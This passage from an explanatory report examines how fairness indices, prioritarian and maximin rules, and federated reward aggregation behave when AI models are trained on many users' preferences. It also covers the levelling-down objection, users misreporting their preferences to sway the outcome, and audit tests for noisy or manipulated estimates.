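| PickScore, all users | 60.0% | 0.14 | 8.1 |
| CLIP, users with over 20 test choices | 51.3% | 0.11 | 3.5 |
| PickScore, users with over 20 test choices | 65.4% | 0.08 | 2.4 |

Fine-tuning both raised average accuracy and reduced inequality. But leaving out users with few test choices nearly halved PickScore's Gini coefficient without any change to the model. When a user has only two or three test choices, the model's accuracy for that user can easily be 0 or 100 per cent by luck. Some of the inequality is real, because among users with more than 20 choices, PickScore's accuracy had a standard deviation of 18 points, while chance alone would produce about 10 at most.

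The other two datasets show how an equality score can mislead. In one, 22 people compared street views of Montreal, and the models predicted only 50 to 52 per cent of their choices, which is close to chance. Users were almost equal, with Gini coefficients around 0.01, because the models predicted nobody's choices well.

In the other, 1,000 people with very different tastes rated 100 jokes, and the indices used each person's prediction error instead of accuracy. One method of rescaling the ratings lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.14 to 0.10, but the average error rose from 0.27 to 0.89, and the gap between the largest and smallest errors rose from 0.76 to 2.19. Gowaikar and colleagues suggest that this method may contribute to greater fairness. The rescaling may have changed the units of the errors, so these figures don't show whether anyone was served worse.

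The value of an inequality index also depends on whether a reviewer calculates it from errors or from accuracy. Suppose a model predicts 90 per cent of one user's choices and 95 per cent of another's. The Gini coefficient is 0.01 for their accuracies but 0.17 for their errors. If the model improves to 98 and 99 per cent, the coefficient for errors is still 0.17, although both users have gained and the gap between them has shrunk. At the largest values of γ, an Atkinson index calculated from errors depends on the best-served user, who has the smallest error. Reviewers who want to find badly served people should therefore calculate the indices from benefits, such as accuracy.

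### The levelling-down objection

The policy that leaves everyone at 3 gets a perfect score on both indices. Under that policy, each member of Group 1 is 4 points worse off than under P, each member of Group 2 is 5 points worse off, and nobody in Group 3 is better off.

Parfit used cases like this in his Levelling Down Objection to the view that inequality is bad in itself. On that view, if a misfortune brings the better off down to everyone else's level, the inequality disappears and "its disappearance must be in one way a change for the better". Many people find this absurd, since the change helps nobody.

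The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of egalitarian who also care about how well off people are. Moderate egalitarians never prefer a levelled-down outcome overall, but still think it is better in one respect. Strong egalitarians sometimes do prefer it overall. A developer can adopt the strong view by accident, for example by scoring policies by their average level minus 20 times the Gini coefficient. P would then score 2.75, while an outcome with everyone at 3 would score 3.

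None of the three rules ranks everyone at 3 above P. The sum rule ranks P higher because its total is 590, compared with 300 when everyone is at 3. The priority rule ranks P higher at every γ because some people are better off under P and nobody is worse off. Maximin ranks the two equally because the lowest level is 3 in both. A company that uses maximin should therefore break ties by leximin or by the total, or its training may leave other users worse off than necessary without any effect on the score.

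An inequality index is safer if the reviewer multiplies the average by 1 minus the index. With the Atkinson index, this gives the equally distributed equivalent, so it ranks policies exactly as the priority rule does. With γ = 2, R comes first at 5.52, and the policy that leaves everyone at 3 comes last. Using the Gini coefficient instead also puts R first, and gives the same scores as Buchak's cautious person behind the veil of ignorance.

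By a more general theorem cited in the encyclopedia, any continuous ranking that depends only on wellbeing in the usual way and counts Pigou–Dalton transfers as improvements can be written as total wellbeing minus some measure of inequality. A moderate egalitarian and a prioritarian can therefore agree about every policy and disagree only about the reasons.

Temkin replies that the levelling-down objection relies on an assumption he thinks is false, that an outcome cannot be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. A woman could conceive a child now whose life would be barely worth living, or wait and have a different child with a happy life. Waiting seems better, although having the first child would not be worse for either child, since the second would never exist. One prioritarian response is that levelling down looks wrong even without the assumption. Four people could have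 wellbeing levels of 1, 1, 5 and 5, or of 3, 7, 10 and 15. Calling the first outcome better in one respect seems to overlook how much worse off the poorest are in it.

Even a reviewer who agrees with Temkin needs to know whether a gap closed because some people became better off or because others became worse off. For example, Li and colleagues' attempt to narrow the gaps between demographic groups also lowered one reward model's general quality score. The reviewer should then compare each group's results before and after the change.

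### Four ways to merge groups' rewards

In federated training, as in APPA, each group scores the model's answers privately and a server merges the rewards. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compared four ways to merge them: the average, the minimum, the maximum, and the adaptive weights that APPA also uses, which give more weight to groups with low past rewards.

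The researchers trained Gemma-2B-it, a small language model, on the same global survey questions as in the APPA tests, treating each country as a group. In one task, the model ranked the possible answers by popularity. The score for each country measured how well this ranking matched another model's estimate of that country's opinions. Each answer in the right place added to the score, and higher places counted for more. If only the first of four answers was in the right place, the score was 0.4.

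The fairness index for a question is 1 / (1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of the countries' scores divided by their mean. The table gives the averages over all questions when the researchers also used this score as the training reward.

| Method | Fairness index | Average score | Worst-served country's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
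| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive weights | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

Adaptive weights produced the highest fairness index and average score, but the worst-served country did slightly better under plain averaging. The paper's discussion gives the adaptive method's score for the worst-served country as 0.61, but the table lists 0.61 as the method's average score.

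The researchers also trained the model with a different reward, based on a standard measure of agreement between rankings. With this reward, the maximum came first on all three figures, including the worst-served country's score. This is surprising, since the maximum depends only on the country that is already most satisfied. Perhaps the countries' opinions are so similar that an answer suited to one suits most others, or differences of a few hundredths are noise. The table has no margins of error, and Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that these surveys may make it relatively easy to satisfy different groups at once. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about choices such as R against S, where the groups' interests conflict sharply.

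A second task gives clearer evidence about the fairness index. The model estimated how popular each answer was, and one version of training rewarded it only for putting all the answers in the right order. The index was 1.00 with all four methods, although the model got the order right only about 28 per cent of the time.

The index can also be high when the gaps between users are large. The adaptive method switches to plain averaging when the index reaches 0.9, at which point the standard deviation can still be a third of the mean. Across the company's 100 users, P has an index of 0.90, even though Group 3's level is less than half of Group 1's.

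### Exaggerated stakes and understated levels

Users who know how the company combines their answers may gain by misreporting them. Under the sum rule, they would do this by exaggerating how much they stand to gain or lose. Each member of Group 1 loses 0.2 if the company moves from P to Q. If they all claimed to lose 0.44, the company would keep P. If the scale had no upper limit, one member could achieve the same result alone by claiming to lose slightly more than 14.2.

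Under the priority rule, a group can also benefit from appearing worse off than it is. With γ = 1, the company would choose Q instead of R if Group 1 understated all its levels by 1.5, and P if it understated them by 5. Group 1 prefers both to R.

Maximin is the easiest rule to manipulate if the company applies it to individuals. Suppose one member of Group 2 subtracts 5 from each of his true levels and reports 3 under P, 5 under Q, 3 under R and 1 under S. Q now has the highest minimum, 3.2, so one of the best-off users has changed the company's choice from S to his own favourite. If the company used group averages, he would have to subtract 50 to have the same effect, because his group has 10 members.

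Users can manipulate ordinary comparisons too. A user with a weak preference for one answer will sometimes choose the other. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when labels are noisy in this way and the company pools them, a user gains by choosing more consistently than their real preferences would lead them to. Exaggerating more always helps a little more. The advantage disappears as honest labels become more consistent, because a user who already picks their favourite every time cannot exaggerate any further.

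A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that under any such rule, other people's reports determine a menu of possible model behaviours for each person, who then gets their favourite. Many voting rules are strategyproof if they settle each question separately, use only the direction of each person's preference, and never make an answer less likely when it gains a vote. One example is a lottery in which a randomly drawn person decides each question.

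These rules ignore how much people care. In the worst case, a few people care intensely, nearly everyone else weakly prefers the opposite, and the lottery achieves almost none of the possible welfare. The table shows the losses in real data as a share of the largest possible gain over random choices. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a question.

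| Choices about | Welfare lost with the lottery | Majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Language-model answers | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe these losses as limited, but 42 per cent is a lot to lose in exchange for honest answers. The losses are largest where people disagree most, which is also where a developer most needs a good rule.

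For the company, a lottery over all 100 users would select P 60 per cent of the time, Q 10 per cent and S 30 per cent. The expected total would be 559, about 7 per cent below Q's, and Group 3 would average 3.35.

The lottery cannot give better chances to people who say they are badly off, because people could then gain by lying. But the company can set unequal chances in advance, based on outside information such as housing records, and everyone will still do best by answering honestly. If each member of Group 3 were twice as likely to be drawn as anyone else, the group's average would rise to 3.52 and the expected total would fall to 542.

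A company that wants to keep using stakes and levels can at least make lying less rewarding. It can cap the scale, check a sample of answers against records, and measure stakes by how long users wait for a better answer, so that users who exaggerate have to wait longer.

### Signs of failure and how to test for them

When a reviewer compares many groups, the one that appears worst served usually scores low partly by chance. If a model serves 20 groups equally well and each group's estimate has a standard error of 5 points, the lowest estimate will be about 9 points too low on average. A reviewer can check how reliable the estimates are by splitting each person's comparisons into two random halves and repeating the calculation on each half. Wojtowicz and colleagues did this for their estimates of how each participant's data affected every other participant. The correlation between the two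 sets of estimates was 0.90 for kidney allocation, 0.39 for language-model answers and only 0.08 for trolley problems. Estimates as unreliable as those for trolley problems are of little use in an audit.

Wrong group boundaries are harder to detect, because very different sets of groups can produce the same pooled labels. *Position*, a paper on pooled preference training, argues that when subgroups' preferences conflict, no amount of pooled data can identify both the subgroups' make-up and what each one wants. A reward model can fit the pooled data well and still make systematically wrong predictions about the subgroups, so a low training loss doesn't show that the developer drew the groups correctly.

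To find out whether one person controls the result, the reviewer can remove each person's data in turn and see how the chosen policy and everyone else's wellbeing change. In the maximin example, removing the dishonest member of Group 2 changes the choice from Q back to S. Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a constraint that limits how far the average welfare of everyone except a given person may fall below its level under a reference policy. But someone who really is very badly off may have the same effect as someone who is lying, so the reviewer should check outside records before reducing anyone's influence.

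Finally, some preferences are about harming other people. Suppose that, starting from P, the company could let the assistant make jokes at Group 3's expense. Each member of Group 1 would gain 0.1, and each member of Group 3 would lose 0.15. The total would rise by 1.5, so the company would allow the jokes under the sum rule. It would reject them under maximin or the priority rule with γ = 1, but only because the victims are the worst off. If the worst-off users enjoyed the jokes instead, both rules would give extra weight to that enjoyment. The company has to decide which preferences count as interests before it applies any rule.

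| Failure | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy estimates for a small group | A different group is worst off in each survey | Repeat the calculation on random halves of the data. If the results disagree, collect more labels or use a method for sparse groups such as SharedRep-RLHF |
| Wrong group boundaries | A group's average looks acceptable, but some members are far below it | Split each group by language, income and region, and look for a lower level |
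| Shifted zero | The chosen policy changes after a new survey, although living conditions have not | Check that the anchors have the same meaning for every group and in every survey, then recalculate with higher and lower zeros |
| One extreme reporter controls maximin | The lowest level belongs to one person, whose favourite policy wins | Remove each person in turn, and compare extreme answers with outside records |
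| Malicious preferences counted as interests | An answer scores well mainly because it hurts or insults someone | Ask users why they prefer it, then recalculate without preferences for harming others |
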